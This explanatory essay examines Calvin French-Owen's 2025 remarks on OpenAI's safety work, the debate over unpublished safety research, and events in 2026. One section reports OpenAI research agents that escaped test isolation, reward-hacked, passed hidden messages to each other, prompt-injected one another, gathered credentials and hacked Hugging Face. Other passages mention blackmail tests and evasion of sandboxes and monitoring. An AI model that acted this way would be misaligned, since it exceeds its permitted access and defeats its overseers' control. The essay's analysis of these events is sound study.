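# Calvin French-Owen's "Reflections on OpenAI" and its claim that the company's safety work centers on practical risks

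## What French-Owen wrote and what he was in a position to see

"Reflections on OpenAI" is an essay by the software engineer Calvin French-Owen about the year or so he worked at OpenAI. He published it on his blog on 15 July 2025, about three weeks after he left. Most of it describes working life there, including how fast the company was hiring, how people talked to each other, and how his team released a product in seven weeks. One paragraph, just over a hundred words long, is about safety. French-Owen wrote that a lot of people at OpenAI work on safety, that he saw more attention go to "practical" risks such as hate speech and bio-weapons than to "theoretical" ones such as AI systems seeking power, and that most of the work is unpublished.

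OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory that aimed to make sure artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits everyone. French-Owen came to it from business software. He had co-founded Segment, a data company that Twilio bought for $3.2 billion in 2020 (Shibu, 2025, *Here’s What It’s Like to Work at OpenAI*). He joined OpenAI in May 2024 and left in June 2025, saying he wanted a fresh start after years as a founder. His main project there was Codex, a coding agent that writes and changes software on a user's instructions. So he neither ran OpenAI's safety work nor quit over it, unlike most of the people who had talked about it in public.

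### The safety paragraph

French-Owen told people who read a lot of "Zvi or Lesswrong" that safety is "actually more of a thing than you might guess." Zvi Mowshowitz writes long weekly surveys of AI news and worries above all that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than humans. LessWrong is a forum where much of the argument about existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe) has taken place. Regular readers of either would have seen a lot of criticism of OpenAI.

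Mowshowitz reprinted the whole paragraph in *AI #125*, his survey for that week. French-Owen's opening claim compares OpenAI's safety work with the expectations of people who expect little of it, so he could be right even if the absolute amount were modest. He then wrote, "There's a large number of people working to develop safety systems." This sounds more like a measurement, but he gave no figure, and "large" could mean many things at a company of three thousand. The phrase "safety systems" suggests things that engineers build into a product, such as filters and monitoring for abuse, more than research papers.

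Then comes the distinction for which people remember the paragraph. French-Owen named six practical risks and two theoretical ones and defined none of them. In plain terms they are roughly these:

| His label | Risk | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | Hate speech | Output that attacks people for their race, religion or a similar trait |
| Practical | Abuse | A loose word; probably harassment, fraud, spam and other hostile uses of the product |
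| Practical | Manipulating political biases | Using a model to push people's political views one way or another |
| Practical | Crafting bio-weapons | Helping someone turn a germ or toxin into a weapon |
| Practical | Self-harm | Answers that encourage or help a user to hurt themselves |
| Practical | Prompt injection | Text hidden in material an AI reads that makes it follow an outsider's instructions |
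| Theoretical | Intelligence explosion | A rapid rise in AI capability that comes from AI improving AI |
| Theoretical | Power-seeking | An AI system's gaining resources, access or influence that its developers did not intend it to have |

The next section discusses whether bio-weapons belong in the same group as hate speech and whether power-seeking was still only theoretical in 2025.

French-Owen wrote that "there's definitely people focusing on the theoretical risks" at OpenAI, but that "from my viewpoint, it's not the focus." Read strictly, this is one employee's observation about relative emphasis. He made no claim about budgets, headcount, or what the company's leaders had decided.

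He also offered a reason, "Given the nature of OpenAI", but did not explain what that nature was. He most likely meant that OpenAI serves consumers, since he called it "a consumer company" in another passage that Mowshowitz reprinted, on how closely OpenAI follows Twitter. Shibu reports that it had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one user in a million had a dangerous exchange about self-harm in a given week, that would be 500 people, and a company has to staff for that whatever its founders think about the long run.

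In the last sentence of the paragraph, French-Owen wrote that "Most of the work which is done isn't published" and that OpenAI "really should do more to get it out there." "The work" could mean work on the theoretical risks he had just discussed, or safety work of every kind. Most readers have taken it the second way, which is probably right given how the paragraph opens. The difference matters because a company might publish nearly all of its research on power-seeking and almost nothing about how it catches fraud.

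### His place in the company

French-Owen presented the essay as personal observation. "OpenAI is a big place, and this is my little window into it," he wrote, in a line that Briefly's *Reflections on OpenAI*, an aggregator's digest, quotes in the original English. He warned readers against treating the company as a single thing, since people saw it differently depending on where they worked in it and when they had arrived. The history he sketched helps to explain why. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison copied onto his blog (Willison, 2025), French-Owen compared the early OpenAI to Los Alamos, describing a group of scientists and tinkerers who happened to produce "the most viral consumer app in history" and later took on ambitions to sell to governments and businesses. Someone hired into the laboratory and someone hired into the app business could give different answers when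 asked what the company's safety work is for.

French-Owen joined the app side of OpenAI during a period of rapid hiring. The company had a little over 1,000 employees when he arrived and more than 3,000 a year later, by which time he ranked in the top 30% by length of service. Most of his colleagues had therefore seen even less of the company's past than he had. He knew OpenAI's earlier period, when it was smaller and more of a research laboratory, only secondhand.

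His own team, Codex, was even smaller. As Shibu describes it, it had seventeen people, of whom eight were engineers, four were researchers, and five handled design, marketing and project management. None of them had a safety title, and on most nights of the sprint they worked until eleven or midnight. Such a team does run into safety questions, an obvious one being prompt injection, because a coding agent has to read files that strangers may have written. A launch on that schedule would presumably have put French-Owen in touch with whoever checked the product before release, but it would have given him much less reason to meet someone studying whether a future model might try to gain power.

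Secrecy further limited what French-Owen could see. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos* describes a company that ran almost entirely on Slack, with separate workspaces and layers of permissions that kept many employees out of many conversations. French-Owen wrote that he regularly read about OpenAI's plans in the press before anyone had announced them internally. According to Shibu, the company also barred him from telling anyone in detail what he was working on. An engineer there would notice a large effort more reliably than a small one, and a few people working on power-seeking behind their own permissions would have been nearly invisible to him. French-Owen's "large number of people" is therefore better supported than his "not the focus", and he was right to hedge the second claim.

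When French-Owen first asked about the plan for the next quarter, he was told there wasn't one. Researchers acted as their own "mini-executive", in the phrase that Gizmodo quotes, and started projects without asking permission. Three or four separate prototypes of Codex were in circulation before the company chose to launch one. French-Owen added that researchers tended to work on problems that interested them, and that problems people thought boring or solved might get no attention. If he was right, the "focus" he saw on practical risks over theoretical ones resulted partly from many individual choices, made under whatever rewards the company offered. An employee could describe that focus accurately and still know little about what OpenAI's leaders wanted it to be.

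### The first reception

The press mostly ignored the safety paragraph. Shibu wrote about the Codex sprint, the lack of email and the movement of staff between OpenAI and Meta. Thubron's *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession* covered the hours and the attention to social media. It also reported French-Owen's view that everyone he met was trying to do the right thing, but left out what he had written about safety work. Willison admired the essay and picked out the passages on programming languages and on how OpenAI trains large models.

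Gizmodo reported the distinction but changed it. It rendered French-Owen's "more of a thing than you might guess" as a "robust focus on AI safety", which turns a comparison into an endorsement. It called his theoretical risks "science fiction doomsday scenarios", though he had not suggested they were fictional and had pointed out that colleagues were working on them. It then summed up the practical side as engineers trying to stop people from tricking a chatbot into producing malicious code or harmful content, which more or less leaves out the bio-weapons on his list.

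The longest argument was on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. A copy of its front page on the site frontpage shows the essay with 405 points and 222 comments after ten hours. Much of the discussion was about whether to believe French-Owen. Several commenters called the essay a puff piece. One guessed that something had gone wrong inside the company and that he was writing to protect his prospects in Silicon Valley, where few people can risk being on bad terms with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Another noted that he had left just after one year, when new employees commonly receive the first quarter of their promised shares. People who had worked with him at Segment replied that he was among the most authentic people they knew in the industry, that he habitually sought out the hardest problem available, and that he did not need the money. The sceptics were not persuaded,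 and reasonably so, since a rich man who may start another company still wants investors and friends.

One commenter made a more specific claim about equity, that people who criticise OpenAI after leaving lose the shares they have already earned. *OpenAI Exodus*, a post about a wave of departures in the spring of 2024, reported that Altman had to some extent acknowledged the problem with the company's exit agreements and promised to fix it, but had so far offered only private relief to those who contacted him. In July 2025, commenters who said they worked at OpenAI replied that the company had never enforced the term, had since removed it, and had admitted that it was a mistake. A critic then pointed out that OpenAI was not publicly traded, so staff and former staff could sell only in sales the company organised, and argued that shares they were not allowed to sell were worth little more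 than cancelled ones. An employee answered that former staff had received full payouts in every such sale. The critic replied that the company still had the power to keep them from selling, whether or not it had used it. Neither side disputed the restriction itself, so someone who left with OpenAI shares had some reason to avoid criticising the company.

If the sceptics are right about French-Owen's motives, readers should somewhat discount his flattering claims that safety is more of a thing than critics think and that many people work on it. They have much less reason to discount the rest of the paragraph, because someone writing to please OpenAI had no obvious need to say that an intelligence explosion and power-seeking were not the focus, or that the company should publish more. The complaint about publishing is gentle, though, and also a compliment, since it implies that OpenAI has done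 more good work than outsiders can see. Mowshowitz was glad to hear French-Owen's impression and could believe that much unpublished work existed, but he wrote that he could not judge OpenAI on work he could not read, and that keeping it private risked reducing its value.

Other commenters disputed the claim itself without questioning motives. One thought it close to misleading because so many leaders of OpenAI's safety teams had quit or lost their jobs. The best-known case was the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Aaronson, a member of that team, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and that the company was splitting the team up among other teams. This happened in May 2024, the month French-Owen arrived. It is strong evidence about work on theoretical risks, but it supports his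 view that such work was not the main focus. It has little bearing on how many people were building filters or testing for bio-weapons a year later.

A different commenter found the paragraph self-defeating. This commenter pointed out that people who read a lot of Mowshowitz or LessWrong mostly use "AI safety" to mean preventing a misaligned intelligence explosion, one that produces AI systems pursuing aims their developers never intended. French-Owen told those readers that they underrated OpenAI's safety work and then, two sentences later, that the danger they care about was not the focus. Mowshowitz responded similarly that "their safety focus is not my safety focus." Under that narrower meaning, the readers had guessed correctly, and French-Owen's correction works only for someone who also counts hate speech, self-harm and prompt injection as safety issues.

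## Where the line between practical and theoretical risks falls

French-Owen's list of practical and theoretical risks mixes at least three distinctions. The first is whether a harm has already happened or is only predicted. The second is whether it comes from misuse, when a person uses an AI system for bad ends, or from the system's own misalignment. The third is the scale of the harm, which can range from hurting one user to killing thousands of people. The table shows roughly where each risk stood in July 2025.

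| Risk | Evidence | Cause | Possible scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Observed | Usually misuse, sometimes the model's own output | Limited |
| Abuse | Observed | Misuse | Limited in each case, large in total |
| Manipulating political biases | Observed | Misuse, or a slant the model acquired in training | From one voter to a whole country |
| Crafting bio-weapons | Mostly predicted | Misuse | Catastrophic |
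| Self-harm | Observed | The model's answers, usually with no malicious user | One person at a time |
| Prompt injection | Observed | An outsider's misuse of a weakness in the model | Depends on what the agent can reach |
| Intelligence explosion | Predicted | Neither, by itself | Catastrophic |
| Power-seeking | Predicted, apart from laboratory tests | Misalignment | Catastrophic at the far end |

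Neither evidence, scale nor cause cleanly separates French-Owen's six practical risks from his two theoretical ones. Bio-weapons are on his practical list but don't fit there by evidence or scale. Cause works better, but self-harm is hard to place. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines an AI as misaligned when its behavior is out of line with "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent." A chatbot that encourages a distressed user to hurt themselves fits that definition, which would put self-harm, a practical risk, in the same group as power-seeking.

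### Bio-weapons and prompt injection

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised three months before the essay, sets out how the company tests models for severe dangers and decides what safeguards they need. It said that even OpenAI's most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology, though the company expected this to change soon. OpenAI later said that by June 2025 its models were approaching the "High" threshold, the point at which a model gives real help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. The higher "Critical" threshold includes helping an expert create a new threat as dangerous as the worst known pathogens, which OpenAI estimated could kill millions of people. The risk French-Owen called practical was therefore one that OpenAI was preparing for but had not yet seen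 happen.

French-Owen had a reason to list bioweapons among the practical risks, since engineers could do something about them, though "practical" here describes the remedy more than the danger. OpenAI had tests, written by specialists, of how useful a model's answers would be to someone making a weapon. It could train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious use and restrict access. Many of the same methods work against hate speech or fraud.

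Prompt injection was a working security flaw in 2025, so it counts as a practical risk. Its severity depends on what the product can do. Hidden text in a web page might spoil the answer of a chatbot that can only talk, but it could make an agent with access to money or files empty an account or delete data. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model reports much better resistance to prompt injection than the previous model had. The same item also reports a fall in unauthorized transactions, data loss and other damage from the model's own misaligned actions. A user whose agent has just wiped a folder may not be able to tell whether prompt injection or misalignment caused it.

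### Power-seeking after July 2026

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had done it during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see how much they could do, and had tried to isolate them from the open internet. The models reached it anyway and searched for the answers to the test.

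OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account in August. The incident was mainly due to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Many copies of it ran as separate agents, which found ways to leave each other messages, shared what they discovered and divided up the work. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and, separately, administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. An OpenAI team had noticed some of this behavior in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how much the agents were communicating. These tests did not have the monitoring that OpenAI used on many of its training runs.

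OpenAI had not told the agents to target Hugging Face, a point it repeated in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. But the agents had gained access that OpenAI never meant them to have, which makes this a case of power-seeking, though people disagreed about what else it was.

OpenAI first gave a narrow explanation, that the models were "hyperfocused" on a test goal. This is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. The August figures support that reading and suggest that the agents cheated because they were stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. But OpenAI also found that some agents had stopped working on their own problems and begun gathering credentials and access that might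 be useful to the group. It called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that current models could already cause a loss of control.

Outsiders took different lessons from the Hugging Face hack. Fortune (2026) described it as the first significant autonomous AI hack. Two members of Congress mentioned it when they introduced a bill to let the government order AI models shut down, though *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill was drafted before the disclosure. Willison saw the hack as the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to AI models was making software harder to secure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said it proved that no company could solve AI safety by working in secret.

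The incident may have been power-seeking even if it was also reward hacking. The old argument about power-seeking holds that access and resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system may seek them even if it doesn't value power for its own sake and its goal is as small as passing a test, as it was here. The incident supports only limited conclusions, though. In later trials, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in ChatGPT. Some agents saw what the others were doing and refused to join, and OpenAI described no plan by the agents that outlasted the tests. Most of the public detail also comes from OpenAI, though two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own report on the same day. As of August 2026, AI systems have been documented taking access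 they should not have, though an AI system taking power from humanity is still a prediction.

The incident also involved something close to prompt injection, which French-Owen lists as a practical risk. One agent hesitated because it did not think it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. This weakness helped produce a failure of the kind he lists as theoretical. OpenAI has since begun training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions.

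### Intelligence explosion

The word "theoretical" fits an intelligence explosion better, because nobody has observed one. People disagree about how close one is and how much it would change. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes how one could happen. In it, a fictional company uses its own models to speed up its research. The models overtake its best human researchers during 2027, and by the end of that year there is AI far more capable than any person.

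Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a very different view that month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to take decades because people and organizations are slow to change how they work. They call AI a tool that people can and should keep under control, and reject the idea that it is something like a separate, superintelligent species.

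The two forecasts conflict only in part, because one is mostly about what AI will be able to do and the other is mostly about how quickly the world will change as a result. A laboratory could speed up enormously while hospitals and courts took years to reorganize. The forecasts do conflict over whether AI research is subject to similar delays. If people still have to choose research directions and judge the results, they may hold up progress for longer than the scenario allows. OpenAI's own staff already use coding agents for some of the work, but it is still a forecast that AI will speed up its own development fast enough to count as an explosion.

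### OpenAI's own categories

OpenAI's published lists classify risks differently from French-Owen. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company sorted failures by cause into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. It wrote that each type includes risks "from already present to speculative" and from harm to one person up to an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving." This separates a risk's cause, how speculative it is and how severe it is, which French-Owen's labels combine.

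OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only severe harms, on the order of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To become a "Tracked Category", which OpenAI measures most closely, a risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Since April 2025, OpenAI has had three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It puts less developed concerns into "Research Categories".

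| French-Owen's item | Nearest failure type | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Misuse, though OpenAI does not name it | Outside |
| Abuse | Misuse, which includes scams and phishing | Outside, except for severe cyberattacks |
| Manipulating political biases | Misuse | Removed in this revision |
| Crafting bio-weapons | Misuse | Tracked |
| Self-harm | Misaligned AI, by the broad definition | Outside |
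| Prompt injection | Not named; could be either misuse or misaligned AI | No category of its own |
| Intelligence explosion | No exact match; societal disruption covers some effects | Tracked, as AI self-improvement |
| Power-seeking | Misaligned AI | Research Categories, including autonomous replication |

Three months before French-Owen called an intelligence explosion theoretical, OpenAI's safety framework put AI self-improvement on the same short list of extreme dangers as bio-weapons and set thresholds for it. A model reaches "High" when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of "Critical" is progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Of French-Owen's six practical risks, only bio-weapons made the list. He may still be right about where people spent their time, because OpenAI handles smaller harms outside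 the framework, and the list doesn't show how many people work on each danger.

The framework gives French-Owen's claim more support on power-seeking. OpenAI judged that a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown was not yet understood well enough to track, and made it a research topic instead. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the revision, points out that cyber was the only category in which a high score triggered safeguards against misalignment. Cyber proved to be a good choice. OpenAI had warned in the framework that a skilled hacking model able to work alone for long stretches might get past the sandboxes and monitoring meant to contain it.

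OpenAI dropped persuasion, including political manipulation, from its Preparedness Framework because it did not meet the new definition of severe harm, and said it would rely on usage policies and investigations instead. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the previous version had described a model persuasive enough to move almost anyone to act. In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. It covers four risk areas: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyber offense, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. After the Hugging Face incident, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the Preparedness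 Framework would change too.

French-Owen's terms "practical" and "theoretical" also appear in *How we think about safety and alignment*, where OpenAI promised to work in public on the "practical aspects of AI safety" and to learn from releasing products "rather than just theoretical principles." There, "theoretical" describes studying dangers by reasoning about them before there is evidence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superhuman AI could well cause human extinction, objected to OpenAI's approach in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. It rejected the idea that scientists can study future risks only by continuing to build more powerful systems. If the first clear evidence of a danger might be a catastrophe, calling the danger theoretical is a poor reason to delay addressing it.

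### Two kinds of work

French-Owen's labels make the most sense as descriptions of jobs. Some people at an AI company protect a product that customers use now or will use next month. They train refusals, look for fraud, test for dangerous biological knowledge and block hidden instructions. Others study how systems that do not exist yet might behave. All eight of his examples fit this division, even bio-weapons, and his work on Codex put him closer to the first group. OpenAI made a similar distinction in its Preparedness Framework, which has one set of safeguards against a malicious user and another against a misaligned model.

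The line between practical and theoretical risks was never perfectly clear, because OpenAI's preparedness team tested products about to ship for disasters that had not happened. (The Financial Times reported that the company broke up this team in July 2026; OpenAI disputes that and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).) The line became less clear as the products became agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) arranged the company's safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release, and planned for both misuse and misalignment at the last stage. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began checking for misaligned behavior whenever a customer's use of the model involves tools. An engineer launching a coding agent on that model would have to deal with misalignment before the product shipped.

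## Why most of the safety work was unpublished

French-Owen wrote that OpenAI should publish more of its safety work, but he didn't explain why so much of it was unpublished. In a short LessWrong post, *Why do frontier labs keep a lot of their safety research unpublished?*, Rauno Arike (2025) quoted French-Owen's paragraph and asked for the reason. Companies usually hide from competitors any method that makes their models more capable. Arike thought safety research was different, because a lab could publish most of it without revealing how its models work, as OpenAI's rival Anthropic had shown. Publishing would also improve OpenAI's reputation, at least with people like LessWrong's readers. The company may have feared leaks anyway, or papers may have taken too long to write.

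### Answers from inside OpenAI

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, thought the question was partly mistaken because OpenAI had published most of its research relevant to existential risk, or x-risk. He said the unpublished work was usually about practical risks, and "there just isn't that much xrisk stuff, period." If Gao is right, French-Owen's statement about unpublished work applies to safety work in general but not to work on dangers like power-seeking.

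Gao attributed the lack of publication to incentives. He wrote that OpenAI values doing things in the real world over academic publishing, so it rewards people for getting safeguards into use. A researcher who improves how ChatGPT handles a suicidal user gets little credit for the extra work of writing it up. Gao was only guessing about practical safety, since his own research was on x-risk, but his explanation fits what French-Owen had seen on the Codex team.

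He also said the company welcomes safety work more when it makes models more useful. Colleagues were generally confused when he told them that good safety research should avoid advancing capabilities. This weakens Arike's premise, because if researchers favor projects that improve both safety and capabilities, a larger share of their results will be worth hiding from competitors. Another commenter in Arike's thread gave the example of a method that stops models from reward hacking the tests that check their code, which would also be valuable to anyone selling a coding agent.

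Gao thought part of the disagreement was about the word "safety". He wrote that OpenAI's use of the word is closer to its ordinary meaning than LessWrong's, although he considers LessWrong's more useful for making the future go well. A layperson who heard that OpenAI had a lot of unpublished safety work would probably imagine something like fraud detection and protection for children. By Gao's account, that would be closer to the truth than hidden research on superintelligence.

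Someone in the thread also suggested that OpenAI avoided publishing on x-risk because it didn't want to draw attention to the subject. Gao said he had never encountered such resistance. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, replied that he had, "in a few different projects and contexts unfortunately." Gao then acknowledged hearing from people he trusted that the company had probably blocked several x-risk publications, and said he might just have been lucky. He added that he was unusually willing to ignore incentives, and accepted that he would miss out on promotions and respect because of his choice of research. He guessed that most people who tried to do the same work would find OpenAI much less pleasant.

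Adler did not name the projects or describe what happened to them, and Gao's later remarks are secondhand. But Gao's concession is more credible because it went against his employer and his own earlier answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over its approach to safety, had already told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence. He said the communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what was appropriate to publish.

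The two accounts can both be true, because OpenAI could publish nearly all the x-risk research its staff finish and still discourage them from starting it. A researcher who expects a fight over a paper may pick another topic, leaving no unpublished paper to count. French-Owen's remedy, to "get it out there", would work for practical research that already exists, but not for x-risk research that nobody did.

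### Safety hoarding

*On closed-door AI safety research* (2025), a longer LessWrong post that drew on this exchange, introduced the term "safety hoarding" for a lab's withholding of important safety research for commercial reasons. It expresses confidence that the leading labs withhold some safety research, but much less confidence about why. It acknowledges that mundane reasons, such as lack of time, probably account for most unpublished work. The table lists its main explanations and the evidence for each at OpenAI.

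| Explanation | How it would work | Evidence at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Papers take time, and small engineering improvements may not seem worth writing up | Gao on what the company rewards |
| Dual use | The research would also help others build more capable models | Gao says OpenAI favors such research, but names no withheld paper |
| Reputation | A lab known as the safest would lose its advantage if others copied its methods | None |
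| Regulatory advantage | A lab with methods in reserve could comply with stricter laws before its rivals | None |
| Cost | Publishing a method that is too expensive to use would invite criticism for not using it | None |
| No solution yet | Describing a danger without a remedy looks bad | Adler, and a former policy researcher |

There is less evidence for these explanations than their number suggests. The post begins its case about OpenAI with French-Owen's paragraph and the comments by Gao and Adler, so it isn't independent confirmation of either. It adds testimony from two unnamed former employees. One, a policy researcher, said that approval to publish had become harder to get over several years, especially for a paper that presented a problem without a solution. The other described a better experience, saying that the Superalignment team mostly had freedom to publish before OpenAI broke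 it up.

An episode from OpenAI's economic research fits the policy researcher's description. Cunningham, an economist, left in 2025 amid claims that the company was silencing research, and at least one other member of the team had also left in recent months, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff he did not want them to avoid hard subjects, but said OpenAI was "an actor in the world" as well as a research institution, and that people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes." OpenAI denied suppressing anything and said it had expanded its economic research. Kwon's reasoning is respectable, since a company that causes a problem should try to fix it. But if reviewers apply it strictly, outsiders will hear last about the problems that take longest to fix.

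One reader of the post pointed out a gap in the commercial explanations. A business will pay for a model that doesn't embarrass it or delete its files. It has little reason to pay extra for a supplier that is slightly less likely to cause human extinction, since everyone shares that risk whichever supplier it chooses. A lab therefore gains more by withholding methods that make its product reliable than by withholding methods that matter only in a catastrophe. Most of the withheld work would then be practical, which matches what Gao said about the unpublished work. But the effort explanation would also lead to mostly practical work going unpublished, so we can't use Gao's observation to decide between them.

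The reply was that the two kinds of safety are hard to separate. A model that diverts computing power to unauthorized tasks costs the customer money now and may be an early sign of something much worse. The Hugging Face incident a year later makes this reply look stronger, because a method that could have stopped those agents would also have been very valuable to OpenAI's customers.

The best-documented case of safety hoarding in the post comes from the self-driving car industry. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people who work in it and found that many companies kept crash data private because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive edge. This shows that businesses do withhold safety knowledge when safety helps them sell. But the incentive is unusually strong for self-driving cars, because a company has to demonstrate safety before it can put them on the road, while AI companies in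 2025 could release a chatbot without any comparable demonstration.

Some secrecy is also sensible. Publishing a working way around a released model's safeguards would help attackers, and an account of how models deceive their testers could end up in the training data of later models. Publishing can also hurt the lab. One commenter complained that after Anthropic published tests in which its model Claude blackmailed people, the news coverage vilified Claude and in effect punished the company for reporting the result.

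### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind had the most formal publishing restrictions of the three labs that *On closed-door AI safety research* compares. The post cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that the lab had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and required researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former staff said the lab had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. These rules apply to AI research in general, so it's unclear from them how much of the delayed work was about safety.

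Anthropic looks better than OpenAI and Google DeepMind on publishing safety research. A prominent member of its technical staff said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. In 2025 another senior researcher said people there were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed the usefulness of a paper against the effort of writing it. Both worked for Anthropic at the time, while the complaints about OpenAI and Google DeepMind come mostly from people who had left. Former staff can speak more freely but are also more likely to be unhappy, so some of the difference between the labs may come from whom the post's author was able to ask.

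All three labs had published safety research that could have embarrassed them. OpenAI, for example, had warned that training a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning might teach it to hide them. In March 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. The public description of the agreement doesn't appear to include methods for keeping a misaligned model under control. Sharing those methods privately would avoid most of the bad publicity, but it wouldn't inform outside researchers.

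### What OpenAI published later

In December 2025, less than five months after French-Owen's essay, OpenAI opened an alignment research blog with an introduction and two technical posts. A member of the alignment team who had joined that January gave a reason for the blog that closely resembles French-Owen's account. She had found more safety research at OpenAI than she expected, but much of it had no suitable outlet because it was too short or informal for the company's main blog and most of her colleagues weren't on LessWrong. This is good evidence for the effort explanation, at least for part of the unpublished work, because a blog for rougher work can spare researchers the labor of producing a polished paper.

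The introduction drew criticism almost at once for describing OpenAI's research as aiming at AI that could improve itself. A LessWrong reader objected that a safety team should first find out whether anyone could build such AI safely. OpenAI's researchers conceded that they should have addressed this and added a link to an earlier statement that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. Outsiders could argue with OpenAI's position because the company had published it, which is much of what Mowshowitz had wanted when he said he could not judge unpublished work.

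The blog addresses only part of French-Owen's complaint because it is for alignment research, and according to Gao most of the unpublished work was on practical risks such as abuse. A team that catches scammers has good reason not to publish its methods, but it could still publish how often those methods work.

OpenAI went further after the Hugging Face incident. Wright (2026) reports in *OpenAI Ousts Three Safety Researchers for Allegedly Mishandling ‘Sensitive Information’* that on 16 September 2026 the company announced a framework for reporting misaligned behavior soon after seeing it, even when it has not "fully explained or mitigated" the behavior. The former policy researcher had described OpenAI resisting papers that present a problem without a solution, and the framework reverses that practice. It covers incidents, though, and leaves open how OpenAI reviews research papers. Wright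 also mentions reporting that OpenAI had not been fully transparent with the outside groups it invited to study the Hugging Face hack.

### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). In three and a half years there, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of leading models. These reports are a large exception to the idea that OpenAI does not publish its safety work, although they describe particular products rather than research that another lab could build on.

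Robinson explained his resignation in an Atlantic article on 3 October 2026, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". His main complaint was speed. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*), an approach he thought had become too dangerous. He wanted slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*).

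French-Owen's account gives little direct support to the charge that OpenAI withheld safety research. It makes it more plausible that the work went unpublished because publishing takes effort, since a safety team that is always preparing the next launch will have trouble finding time to write papers.

### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, that it had "parted ways" with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for mishandling sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the two outside groups examining it. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had announced the alignment research blog on X ten months earlier.

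The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (2026). They denied leaking information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and said the resulting article had damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. According to the letter, Korbak followed the existing policies while OpenAI was still writing new ones for the investigation, and Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents with people at other organizations.

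The reasons that OpenAI gave them, by their own accounts, were not all alike:

| Person | What they say OpenAI told them | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He lost his job because of how he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident |

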